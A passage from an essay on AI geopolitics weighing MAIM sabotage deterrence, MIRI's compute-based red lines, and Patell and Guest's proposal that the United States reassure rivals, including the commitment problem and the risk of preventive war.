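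Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, make a more modest claim that is easier to accept. They say MAIM could be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence, because the risk of sabotage would make the most dangerous methods less attractive and force developers to spend resources on defence. An uncertain threat might slow a race this way, but it would be much less suited to holding every country below a fixed level of AI for years, since a country could pass that level while nobody dared to attack.

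MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute. Governments can observe factories and large data centres more easily than the abilities of an unfinished AI model, and they would have more time to respond. The model of strikes on compute also supports acting early. But in the same model, governments would have to threaten war over chips when the evidence that those chips were dangerous was weakest. They would also have to give up many of the ordinary benefits of AI, which makes such a line harder to agree on and to defend at home.

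Patell and Guest propose reducing a rival's reason to attack instead. The United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and back the promise with limits on its military or its AI systems. This runs into the commitment problem, because an American government that had gained overwhelming power might no longer care about the consequences of breaking its word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also think preventive war is especially plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest answer that even partial reassurance might be enough to persuade China that an attack was not worth the risk, because China would be unsure whether such overwhelming power was possible, whether the United States would achieve it and whether it would use it for conquest.
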